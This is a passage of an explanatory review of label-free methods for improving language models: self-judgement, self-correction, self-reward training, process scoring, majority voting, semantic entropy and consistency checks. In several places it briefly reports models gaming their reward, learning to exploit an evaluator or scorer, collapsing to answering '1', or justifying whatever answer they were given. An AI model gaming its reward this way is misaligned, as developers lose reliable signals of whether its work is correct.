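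Song and colleagues avoid this by measuring what the judgements achieve. Let J(f) be the average accuracy of model f. A judge g scores the answers, and the developer keeps those above a threshold, or more generally gives each answer a weight w that depends on its score. Writing f[w(g)] for the answers after this weighting, the gap is

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(g)]) − J(f).

When the model judges itself, f and g are the same. If 60 per cent of all its answers are right, and 70 per cent of the answers it keeps are right, the gap is 10 percentage points. Because an accurate model has less room to improve, Song and colleagues also divide the gain on each question by the largest gain possible. In this example, that gives 10 ÷ 40, or 25 per cent. The gap is positive whenever right answers tend to get more weight than wrong ones. A judge that gives every answer the same score has a gap of zero, even if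 its accuracy looks high.

They sampled 128 answers to each question from a range of base models. On school mathematics, the smallest models gained nothing by judging themselves, although they could solve some of the problems. With a written critique, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used to train the model. They also let models judge each other. The gap grew with a stronger judge but shrank with a stronger writer, because the writer's remaining mistakes were harder to spot. Solutions written to deceive can also fool a weak judge. Developers can therefore benefit from using a stronger model as the judge, unless their own model is already the best.

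Self-checking helps only if the model can carry out the check, even when the check is easy. Completing a large Sudoku grid is hard, but checking one only means looking for repeated numbers. Song and colleagues tested Qwen-2 models on small four-by-four puzzles. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8 per cent of them, and selecting answers by its own verdicts added 17 points. The smaller models gained essentially nothing. Song and colleagues suggest that these models had probably seen people check mathematics in their training text but not Sudoku grids.

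The gap was close to zero for trivia questions. The 72-billion-parameter model answered 41 per cent of them correctly, and filtering changed this by less than a third of a percentage point. Song and colleagues had expected this. They reasoned that a model has either learned a fact or it hasn't, and that it needs the same fact to check an answer as to produce one.

Davidson and colleagues reached a different conclusion about facts, finding that models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. They trained eight models on sentences stating 150 invented facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari. The gap between recognising and producing answers usually closed with further training. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the original answers collapsed, while the ability to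 recognise them declined more slowly.

GPT 5.4 showed the same pattern on basketball games from 2013. It gave the correct score half the time when asked for it, but accepted 80 per cent of correct scores and rejected 88 per cent of false ones. Davidson and colleagues imagine that Alice and Bob disagree about a result and Alice is right. If the model judges both claims, it accepts only Alice's 70 per cent of the time and only Bob's 2.4 per cent. In the remaining cases it accepts both or neither. These figures come from multiplying the separate rates, so they assume that the model's errors on the two claims are independent.

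The two results can be reconciled. Alice supplies the right answer, whereas in the trivia test the model had to produce the candidates itself, and if it could not recall a fact, the right answer might not be among its 128 attempts. The wrong answers were also its own, so it was more likely to rate them as plausible than it would someone else's errors. The gap between recognising and recalling also appears only for facts the model has seen often enough to recognise but not to recall. It does both well for well-known facts and both poorly for obscure ones, such as most old lottery numbers. A plausibility judgement should therefore help the loop more when the candidates come from somewhere else, such as a user or another model.

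A model may also accept an answer that is true only at a different time. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with a new version and continued training, the models began giving the new answer but still accepted the old one. Similarly, on questions about the weekly American pop chart, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 were worse at rejecting a song that had held the position a week earlier or later than at rejecting another song from the top ten. Turkey moved its capital from Istanbul to Ankara in 1923, but few texts that call Ankara the capital add that Istanbul no longer is. A model that accepts both cities may have learned two statements that were true at different times, and judging each answer separately will not reveal the conflict.

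### Contradicting and correcting its own answers

In September 2023 ChatGPT correctly answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but answered "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15 was true or false. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, measured how often models contradict themselves like this. They designed their tests so that a model could not get full marks by approving every answer. On some tasks they asked the model for a deliberately wrong answer half the time, and in those cases counted it as consistent only if it later called the answer wrong. On others they showed the model its answer beside an alternative, in random order, and checked which it preferred. A model that ignores the answers scores about 50 per cent on either test.

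GPT-4 was consistent 76 per cent of the time on average, compared with 79 per cent for the older GPT-3.5. GPT-4 reached 95 per cent on trivia, but only 62 per cent on puzzles that required changing one number in an equation to get a new total, and 52 per cent when it had to follow one instruction over a conflicting one. Models were usually more consistent on tasks they were good at. A contradiction alone does not show whether the answer or the verdict is wrong, and a developer who trusted ChatGPT's verdict over its answer would have discarded the correct sum.

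Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on its own answers and verdicts, after discarding the pairs in which the two conflicted. Three rounds of this raised the consistency of Alpaca-30B, an open model, from 65 to 94 per cent, while training on all the pairs resulted in 63 per cent. Accuracy also improved, without any labels. The average gains were 16 per cent for answers and 6.3 per cent for verdicts according to the abstract, but 14 and 8.5 per cent according to the introduction. A model can become more consistent by approving its own mistakes, so the gains in accuracy are better evidence for the method than the rise in consistency.

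Correcting an answer requires more than judging it, because the model must also find a better one. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again. The models received no outside information at any point. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
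|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, school mathematics | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama-2, school mathematics | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

Every model did worse after reviewing its work. Some of the losses are very large, but others are small. GPT-4-Turbo's final loss amounts to three of the 200 questions that every model except GPT-3.5 answered per test. GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones. The common-sense test is multiple choice, and its wrong options often look relevant. Huang and colleagues think that asking the model to look for problems made it more likely to choose one of them.

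Earlier studies had reported large improvements from the same procedure. Huang and colleagues found that some of them had used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model revised only wrong answers. Using the answer key this way raised GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense test from 75.8 to 89.7 per cent. But on a multiple-choice test, retrying only the wrong answers would raise the score even if every retry were a random guess. In another study, the first prompt lacked instructions that appeared in the request for a revision. When Huang and colleagues added them to the first prompt, the model's initial score improved to 81.8 per cent, and self-correction lowered it to 75.1.

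*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) disputes the conclusion. It reports that self-correction works if the prompt doesn't hint that the answer is wrong and the temperature is zero, so that the model always chooses its most probable next token. The suggestion about prompts is sensible, and one of the prompts that Huang and colleagues tried cut Llama-2's first-round drop in mathematics from 18.5 points to 4. But they had already tested GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 at zero temperature, telling them that the answer could be correct or incorrect, and both still got worse. The reply is too weak to overturn the earlier result because it covers only four models and six sets of questions, focuses on a common-sense test and gives no error bars.

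Newer reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, do much of their checking within a single response, without a separate request for a review. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted errors into models' reasoning and let them continue. The models often recovered, including some that had not been trained as reasoning models. This shows that a model can detect a mistake without being told to look for one, but inserted errors may be easier to detect than the model's own.

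More reasoning helps most when the model can work out the answer again. It can catch a multiplication error by repeating the calculation another way, but it can't work out the score of a basketball game it never learned. This fits Davidson and colleagues' finding that extra reasoning barely improved GPT 5.4 or Gemini 3 on recalled facts. Huang and colleagues' results are therefore a poor guide to how current models do mathematics, but on questions that depend on memory, models still have the difficulty they identified in telling which answers to leave unchanged.

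### Turning the verdict into a reward

A developer can also train on the verdict, as Greenblatt proposed. Yuan and colleagues did so over several rounds in their 2024 work on self-rewarding language models. Pang and colleagues used a similar scheme with small models of 80 million to 3 billion parameters, which raised average accuracy on a set of difficult reasoning tasks from 31.2 to 37.1 per cent. They also tried using the verdict without training, by letting the model answer again whenever it judged its first attempt wrong. This raised accuracy on some tasks but lowered it on others, such as a puzzle about tracking five objects as people swap them, where accuracy fell from 13.7 to 10.6 per cent.

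Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, use P(True) almost unchanged as a reward. A model writes several solutions to a problem. An evaluator, which can be the same model, sees the problem and one solution at a time, together with the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives to "Yes". With several questions k and several evaluators j, the developer chooses weights w and v and adds up the results:

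r(x, y) = Σⱼ vⱼ Σₖ wₖ log pⱼₖ,

where pⱼₖ is the probability that evaluator j gives to the desired answer to question k. Training then compares each solution with the average for its group. If three solutions get a "Yes" with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, their rewards are −0.11, −0.51 and −1.61. The average is −0.74, so training makes the first two more likely and the third less likely.

Training depends only on how plausible the solutions in the group are relative to each other, so if all three are wrong, it still makes the most plausible one more likely. With an answer key, all three would get a reward of zero and the model would not change.

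On school mathematics, the method raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy from about 30 per cent to over 90 per cent after a short period of training. This nearly matched an otherwise identical model rewarded from the answer key. Results were similar whether the evaluator was the model being trained or a frozen copy from before training. With much longer training, though, the model learned to exploit the evaluator, and the model's accuracy collapsed.

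So quick a rise from 30 to 90 per cent probably came mostly from elicitation, meaning that training brought out an ability the model already had. Some of it may have come from the model learning to put its final answer in a box, since any answer outside the box counted as wrong. Song and colleagues found that part of the improvement in their own self-training experiments came from models learning the required format. The result is weak evidence that the model learned new mathematics, but it still matters because a developer without an answer key would still want to bring out the ability.

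The evaluator can also judge whether a solution's reasoning leads to its answer, which an answer key cannot show. Rentschler and Roberts trained models on problems that came with the correct answer, then tested them with a random wrong answer in its place. Models rewarded for correctness, whether by the key or by the evaluator, had learned to justify whatever answer they were given. They rewarded another model when the evaluator judged that the solution led logically from the question to an answer, even if that answer did not match the one supplied. This model mostly ignored the wrong answer and got over 80 per cent of the problems right.

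They then tested whether models would stick to a supplied text even when it contradicted what they had learned in training. Rewarding answers that exactly matched a key raised accuracy on this test from 28.2 to 61.8 per cent, and adding a reward for answers that the evaluator judged the text to support raised it to 70.4 per cent. But the extra reward lowered average accuracy on the ordinary reading questions used for training from 62.1 to 57.0 per cent, and accuracy on one set that involves counting and arithmetic fell by more than half. The evaluator's judgement was used alongside an answer key, so the experiment does not show how well it would have worked alone.

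### Scoring each step

A single verdict on a long solution gives no indication of where it went wrong. A process reward model scores every step, but training one normally requires people to mark the steps or an answer key from which a program can infer the marks. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, replace the marks with a language model's own probabilities. They write a plus sign after each step up to a suspected mistake and a minus sign after the mistake itself, and ask how probable the model finds these signs. If p⁺ₜ is the probability of a plus after step t, and p⁻ⱼ the probability of a minus after step j, the score for a first mistake at step j is

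S(j) = log p⁻ⱼ + Σ log p⁺ₜ, summed over all steps t before j.

Suppose a solution has three steps and the model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 to the plus sign at those steps. The probability that the first mistake is at step one is 0.10, at step two it is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and at step three it is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. The probability that there is no mistake is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 0.22. According to the model's probabilities, then, the solution most likely first goes wrong at step three.

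Gadetsky and colleagues go further by scoring many solutions together. They put the marked solutions in one prompt, so that earlier ones serve as examples for later ones, and train a separate scorer to find the marks with the highest joint score. Unlike a single verdict, the joint score captures some of the coherence between answers. But it could also become very high when every solution was marked as having its mistake in the same place, regardless of where the real mistakes were, so they had to add a correction to stop the scorer from learning this pattern.

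The scorer started as Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and was trained on worked mathematics solutions with the human marks removed. The baseline was the same model judging each solution separately. Performance was measured by F1, which combines accuracy on solutions with a mistake and on solutions without one, and is low if either is low. On school problems, the scorer reached 58.3 and the baseline 49.8. On the hardest set, which contains olympiad-level problems, the scorer reached 39.8 and the baseline 26.6. That is a large improvement, but the scorer is still often wrong on these problems.

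The scorer averaged 60.1 per cent across three mathematics tests when it chose the best of eight solutions written by another model. Nine scorers trained with human marks or answer keys averaged between 60.0 and 60.8. All ten were well short of the 69.1 that a perfect chooser would have reached, and they finished within a point of each other, so the results are weak evidence of which is best. The benefit was clearer for a weak model. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has a billion parameters, rose from 14.6 per cent with one attempt to 31.7 when the scorer chose from 256. With larger models, taking the most frequent answer was already hard to beat.

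Gadetsky and colleagues also used the scorer as a reward. A mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 47.3 per cent on the three tests after training on the scorer's rewards, and 43.2 per cent after training on an answer key. An answer key checks only the final result, while the scorer assesses every step, which may be why training on the scorer worked better even though it is less reliable. However, one of the three models they trained learned to exploit the scorer before training finished. All these experiments were in mathematics, where textbooks and forums contain many examples of people checking each other's steps. Model-written arguments about history or law would be a harder test, because training text contains far fewer examples of people checking such arguments line by line.

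## Comparing repeated answers to the same question

A developer who has no correct answer to check against can ask the question again and see whether the model's answer changes. Since the model samples its words, it may reason differently each time and reach a different result. Self-consistency, or majority voting, takes the answer that comes up most often. This method doesn't require the model to judge its own work, so it can help even when the model does that badly.

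### Taking a vote

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method in three steps. They put a few worked examples in the prompt, so that the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. They then sample many responses, because taking the most probable token every time would produce the same response again and again. Finally, a program picks out the final answer in each response, ignores the reasoning, and counts. If the answers are a₁ to aₘ, the method returns the answer a with the largest value of

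Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a),

where 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if the i-th answer is a, and 0 if it is not. The method relies on the idea that several correct lines of reasoning lead to the same right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong ones.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM got 56.5 per cent right when it chose the most probable token at each step, and 74.4 per cent when the final answer was chosen by a vote among forty of its answers. UL2, a weaker model with 20 billion parameters, gained fewer points, rising from 4.1 to 7.3 per cent.

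Wang and colleagues also tested whether the model's own probabilities could improve the count. Weighting each response by its probability, adjusted for length, gave 74.1 per cent accuracy, no better than counting them equally, because the model assigned similar probabilities to its right and wrong responses. They then averaged the probabilities for each answer instead of adding them, which removes the effect of the answer's frequency. Accuracy fell to 22.1 per cent, far below that of a single response, so almost all the useful information was in the count.

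An answer's share of the vote approximates the total probability that the model gives it, summed over every line of reasoning that leads to it. The answer with the highest total can differ from the one in the most probable single response. Suppose one response ending in "18" has a probability of 5 per cent, and ten responses ending in "16" have 1 per cent each. Then 16 is the more probable answer, at 10 per cent, even though the most probable single response ends in 18. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) presents a sampling method that exaggerates the differences in total probability between answers, whereas earlier methods exaggerated the differences between whole responses. The paper reports better results on mathematics and programming than those methods, in a small fraction of the computing time.

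### When a vote helps

Suppose every question has two possible answers. On 70 per cent of questions, each sampled answer is right with probability 0.6, and on the rest with probability 0.4. A single answer is then right in 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54 of cases. A majority vote of eleven answers is right when at least six of them are, which happens about 75 per cent of the time on the first group of questions and 25 per cent on the second, or about 60 per cent overall.

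| Answers counted | Questions at 0.6 | Questions at 0.4 | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 60 | 40 | 54 |
| Eleven | 75 | 25 | 60 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 0 | 70 |

Taking the most common of a model's repeated answers improves accuracy on questions where the right answer is the most frequent, and reduces it where a wrong answer is more frequent. Suppose the model gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time on 30 per cent of questions, and on the rest gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. A single answer would then be right 46 per cent of the time, but a vote over a very large number of answers would be right on only 30 per cent of questions. If the proportions of the two kinds of question were reversed, a single answer would be right 54 per cent of the time and the vote 70 per cent. The developer could not tell from the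 votes which case applied, because the winning answer would get about 60 per cent of the votes on every question in both.

When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one does not need half the votes to win. If it comes up 40 per cent of the time and six wrong answers come up 10 per cent of the time each, the right answer will almost always get the most votes once enough answers are sampled. This is one reason voting suits arithmetic, where a slip can produce almost any number.

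### Comparing answers in free text

A program can count answers only if it can tell which ones are the same. This is easy for numbers but hard for sentences, because "Ankara" and "It's Ankara" are different strings. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) proposed grouping responses by meaning and then measuring how widely the model's probability is spread over the groups. This measure is the semantic entropy,

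SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) log p(c | x), summed over all meanings c,

where p(c | x) is the total probability of the responses to question x that have the meaning c. It is zero if every response means the same thing, and it rises as the model spreads its probability over more meanings.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Turkey ten times and words each answer differently, naming Ankara in eight and Istanbul in two. If each wording counts separately and equally, the entropy is log 10, or 2.30, the same as if all ten answers disagreed. Grouping the answers by meaning gives shares of 0.8 and 0.2 and an entropy of 0.50.

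A second program or a language model puts two answers in the same group if it finds that each implies the other. "The capital is Ankara" implies "The capital is in Anatolia", but the second doesn't imply the first, so they go in separate groups.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used the score to find answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes another. They tested six models on five sets of questions, sampling ten answers per question. A randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79 per cent of the time. The figure was 69 per cent for entropy over exact wordings and 70 per cent for P(True), the model's own verdict on each answer.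 P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so its disadvantage may be smaller in current models.

The researchers also adapted the method to longer texts. GPT-4 wrote short biographies of 21 people, and a program split the biographies into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the researchers measured how closely the answers agreed. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

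The grouping can go wrong. When one model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the method treated the answers as different and flagged a correct answer as doubtful. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) replaces the implication check with distances between embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. But two sentences that differ only by the word "not" can have similar embeddings despite their opposite meanings. Neither version detects a mistake that the model makes every time, because the entropy is then zero.

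### Training on the most frequent answer

Voting over forty answers takes about forty times as much computation as generating one, for every new question. Training the model on the winning answers can preserve much of the benefit while requiring only one answer per question.

Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, used agreement among PaLM's answers to choose its training data. The model wrote 32 responses to each training question, and a program kept every response that reached the most frequent answer. They then fine-tuned the model on those responses without checking any of them against an answer key. On GSM8K's test problems, the accuracy of a single response rose from 56.5 to 73.5 per cent, almost matching the 74.4 per cent accuracy of the original model's most frequent answers. The trained model's most frequent answers were 82.1 per cent accurate.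 Accuracy also rose on reading comprehension, science questions and tests of whether one sentence follows from another.

Some winning answers were wrong, but they made up a smaller share of the training data than of the winning answers, because they tended to have fewer votes and each vote added one response to the data. A wrong answer that won with ten votes added ten responses, while a right answer that won with thirty added thirty.

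Fine-tuning on the winners teaches a model nothing about the losers. Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, use both. The model writes eight responses to a problem, and a program pairs a response y⁺ that has the most common answer with a response y⁻ that has the least common one. It drops the problem if the winner gets less than half the votes. The weight of the pair is the difference in votes divided by eight, so a winner with six votes and a loser with one get a weight w of 5 ÷ 8, or 0.625. Training then lowers

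L = −w log σ(β log [M(y⁺ | x) ÷ M₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [M(y⁻ | x) ÷ M₀(y⁻ | x)]) − α w log M(y⁺ | x) ÷ |y⁺|.

Here M is the model in training, M₀ is the same model at the start of the round, |y⁺| is the length of the winning response, α and β are constants, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Lowering the first term makes the winner more probable relative to the loser than it was at the start of the round. Lowering the last term raises the winner's own probability.

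The method was tested on Llama-3 8B, a base model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K test problems the model solved after two rounds of training.

| Source of the training signal | Single answer | Vote of eight |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.2 | 51.8 |
| A separate reward model | 50.1 | 61.3 |
| Fine-tuning on winning answers | 56.7 | 62.6 |
| Winners and losers of the vote | 63.9 | 71.1 |
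| Winners and losers by answer key | 64.3 | 72.6 |
| Answer key and votes together | 66.6 | 74.8 |

On these problems the votes were almost as useful as an answer key. The separate reward model did worse, although its developers had trained it partly on GSM8K problems. On harder competition problems, two rounds of the same method raised the score by 5.3 points from 14.5 per cent.

### Rewarding agreement

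The vote can also serve directly as a reward in reinforcement learning. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, have the model answer a question 64 times. If y* is the most frequent answer, then each answer ŷᵢ gets the reward

R(ŷᵢ, y*) = 1 if ŷᵢ = y*, and 0 otherwise.

After each round of training, the model answers again and holds a new vote, so the labels can improve as the model does.

In TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), the model trains on the questions it will be tested on, without seeing their answers. This is reasonable for someone who has a batch of unanswered questions and wants the best answers to them, but it makes the results hard to compare with those of models that had never seen the questions. The table shows the percentage of single answers that were correct before and after training. AIME is a competition for strong school students, MATH-500 is a set of 500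 competition problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains in mathematics are large, and on MATH-500 the first model did nearly as well as a copy trained on the true answers to the same problems. The gains on GPQA are much smaller. GPQA questions require more scientific knowledge, which a model can't work out by trying again. They are also multiple choice, so wrong answers are more likely to match.

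Part of the gain in mathematics probably came from eliciting abilities the model already had. Zuo and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, separately on each of the five difficulty levels in MATH-500. Before training, it solved 25.9 per cent of the easiest problems and 36.3 per cent of those at the middle level. A model that does worse on easier problems is probably failing at something other than mathematics, such as stating its answer in the required form. After training, it solved 71.2 per cent of the easiest problems, and its responses were about a quarter as long as before. On the hardest level, it improved only from 22.3 to 39.2 per cent.

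The method works even when many of the votes are wrong. On AIME, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's first votes picked the right answer to only 37 per cent of the problems, yet 92 per cent of the rewards were correct. Suppose the right answer is 204 and ten responses contain two votes for 113 and one each for eight other wrong numbers. The vote picks 113, so two responses wrongly get a reward of 1, and training makes 113 more probable. The other eight correctly get 0, which Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit". Lucky hits explain less of the method's success than they suggest, because only about 13 per cent of the model's answers were right initially, so giving every answer a reward of 0 would have been correct about 87 per cent of the time.

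Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) give a better explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. All questions share the model's parameters, and the training algorithm sums the updates from many questions before applying them. In their measurements, a question's own reward accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong vote therefore does little damage unless other wrong votes push the model in the same direction.

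The change that results from voting can be written as (1 − β)G + E, where G is the change an answer key would have produced, β is the share of G that voting loses, and E is the part that points in another direction. If the errors on different questions are unrelated, they partly cancel, and E grows only with the square root of the number of questions. G eventually grows in proportion to that number, because right answers to different problems have something in common. Going from 100 questions to 400 then roughly doubles E and nearly quadruples G.

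To test this, they corrupted an answer key and measured whether the model still moved in the right direction. A score of 1 means the same direction as with the true key, 0 an unrelated direction and −1 the opposite direction. Reversing 20 per cent of the marks at random left the score at about 1. When they reversed the same share by a rule, marking the longest right responses as wrong and the shortest wrong ones as right, the score fell to 0.29. At 31 per cent it was −0.13, so the model was moving slightly away from the right answers. Majority voting scored 0.997, so its mistakes behaved like random ones. However, these were mathematics problems, and a popular misconception that affected many questions would behave more like the rule-based errors.

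Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same problems in two separate runs, one using votes and the other an answer key. They tested both resulting models on MATH-500, which had almost no overlap with the training problems. After twenty steps, the accuracy of single answers had risen by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with the key. But the accuracy of a vote among 64 answers rose from 74.7 per cent to only 77.2 with votes, compared with 84.5 with the key. Training on votes mainly brought the accuracy of the model's single answers closer to what its votes had achieved before training.

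Training on votes also corrected some of them. Before training, the model's vote was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems. Training on other problems made it right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as would change through chance differences between samples. The runs were short and used only one model, from a family that sometimes improves even when rewards have nothing to do with correctness. Longer training on votes can destroy the gains, as when a model in *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) learned to answer "1" to almost everything.

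Other researchers have tried to make the votes more reliable. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a vote discards everything but the winner, so an answer that wins by six votes to five counts as much as one that wins by ten to one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, change the model more cautiously when a different sample could easily have produced a different winner. Their method matched or beat the best existing one in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test. It addresses errors that come from counting too few answers. Even with unlimited votes, the model in the two-answer example would still be wrong on 30 per cent of questions, and Wang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such errors are generally impossible to identify without outside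 information.

A developer can also change where the votes come from, or how the program compares the answers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists several such methods. Co-Reward adds a vote on a reworded version of the question, and RLCCF combines the votes of several models. EMPO groups answers by meaning and sets each answer's reward to its group's share of all the responses, which makes voting possible for some questions with free-text answers.

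### Rewarding confidence

Training on votes makes a model more likely to repeat the answer it already prefers. Several methods aim for this directly by rewarding the model for being confident. One of them uses the entropy H of the probabilities for each next token:

r(x, y) = −(1 ÷ |y|) Σₜ H(p(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)).

If the model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33. If it gives each of them 0.5, the entropy is 0.69. Since the reward is minus the average entropy, a response gets more reward when the model's probabilities were concentrated on fewer tokens at each step. The reward can be computed even when a response has no final answer that a program can extract and compare. A related reward, self-certainty, measures how far the model's probabilities are from a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025)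 uses it in a method called Intuitor.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes methods that reduce entropy through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and one that does so during generation, without changing the model's parameters. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports improvements on four mathematics tests and GPQA for models of different families and sizes. Some of the largest gains came from models that initially scored at or near zero because they struggled to follow instructions, so these gains are not evidence of better mathematics. According to *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025), a few training steps on a single unlabelled question can match or beat reinforcement learning with large amounts of labelled data. One question can hardly teach a model much mathematics, and the paper attributes the improvement to better use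 of existing knowledge.

A confidence reward favours confident-sounding responses on every question, so its errors are less likely to cancel than those of majority voting, which goes wrong only on questions where the most frequent answer is wrong. When Wilson and colleagues measured this weakness, Intuitor's reward scored 0.90 on the scale where majority voting scored 0.997. Correcting for response length raised Intuitor's score to 0.97, but the corrected score was only 0.76 to 0.79 with two Llama models that Meta had trained to follow instructions.

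### Models that write the questions too

All these methods need a supply of questions. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, give the model only a topic, such as algebra word problems, and train it in two roles that share parameters. As the proposer it writes a problem, and as the solver it answers the problem several times. Each answer earns the solver a reward of 1 if it matches the majority and 0 otherwise. The proposer earns 1 if the answers partly agree, and 0 if they are all the same, because the problem was too easy, or all different, because it was too hard. For programming, the proposer also writes five unit tests, and the solver's reward is the fraction its program passes.

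During training on arithmetic, the proposer moved from posing problems like 563 + 247 − 189 to ones like 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 79.1 to 94.8 per cent on a separate test of three-digit multiplication, and from 44.0 to 60.0 per cent on linear equations. A related model improved from 32.0 to 39.1 per cent on programming problems. Chen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding them only for using the right format. These models reached 82.6 per cent on multiplication and 55.3 per cent on linear equations, so format could account for most of the gain on linear equations but not on multiplication.

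The proposer's reward excludes problems on which the solver always gives the same answer, but the vote is usually most reliable on those problems. R-Zero, a similar system that He and colleagues describe, gives the proposer the highest reward for problems on which the solver's confidence is near 50 per cent. These problems leave the most room for learning, but their labels are also more likely to be wrong.

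### Merging the attempts

A majority vote can only choose an answer that the model has already given. In *Compute as Teacher*, Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026) instead have a frozen copy of the original model read eight attempts and write a new answer that reconciles them. On MATH-500, Qwen 3 4B was 85 per cent accurate with this method, compared with 81 per cent with a majority vote. When the copy read only one attempt, its answers were little more accurate than the attempts themselves, so the benefit came from comparing several. The new answer differed from the majority answer on about 5 per cent of problems, and it was right in 86 per cent of those cases. On about 1 per cent of problems, it was right even though all eight attempts were wrong.

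The merged answer then becomes the reference for training. In mathematics, an attempt gets a reward if its final answer matches the reference. Medical advice has no final answer to match, so the frozen copy turns the reference into at least five yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a response recommends seeing a doctor. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a separate model, checks each attempt against these criteria. An attempt that meets four of five criteria gets a reward of 0.8.

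Jayalath and colleagues trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on 500 conversations from HealthBench, a set of health questions, using criteria that doctors wrote. Scores rose by up to 30 per cent of their original value on HealthBench and up to 33 per cent on MATH-500. For two of the three models, training with criteria the model wrote worked about as well as training with the doctors' criteria. Progress slowed once a model's attempts became so similar that there were few differences left to reconcile.

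This is better evidence than most that comparing repeated answers can help outside mathematics, but GPT-4o, not the model being trained, marked the responses in both training and the final test. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning what GPT-4o accepts. The criteria can also only be as good as the attempts they are based on. If all eight attempts recommend an outdated dose of a medicine, training will probably reward the model for repeating it.

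## Checking an answer against answers to related questions

If a model recommends the same outdated dose of a medicine in all eight attempts, a ninth will probably repeat it. Asking for the largest safe dose might expose the mistake, because the model may give a figure below the dose it recommended. The two answers cannot both be right, and a program can detect the conflict without knowing the correct dose. To use such conflicts, a developer has to find questions whose answers constrain the first one, measure how badly the answers conflict, and, hardest of all, decide which answer to reject.

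### Relations between questions

The table lists six relations that a program can test. A and B are statements, and P(A) is the probability the model assigns to A.

| Relation | Example | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Will Cavendish bananas fall below half of world banana exports by 2035? Before 2035, will their share of those exports drop under 50 per cent? | The answers are the same |
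| Negation | Will more than half of US senators be women in 2035? Will half or fewer? | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Implication | Will Argentina win the World Cup? Will it get through the group stage? | The second is at least as probable as the first |
| Decomposition | Will it rain tomorrow? Will it be warm and rainy? Will it be cold and rainy? | The last two probabilities add up to the first |
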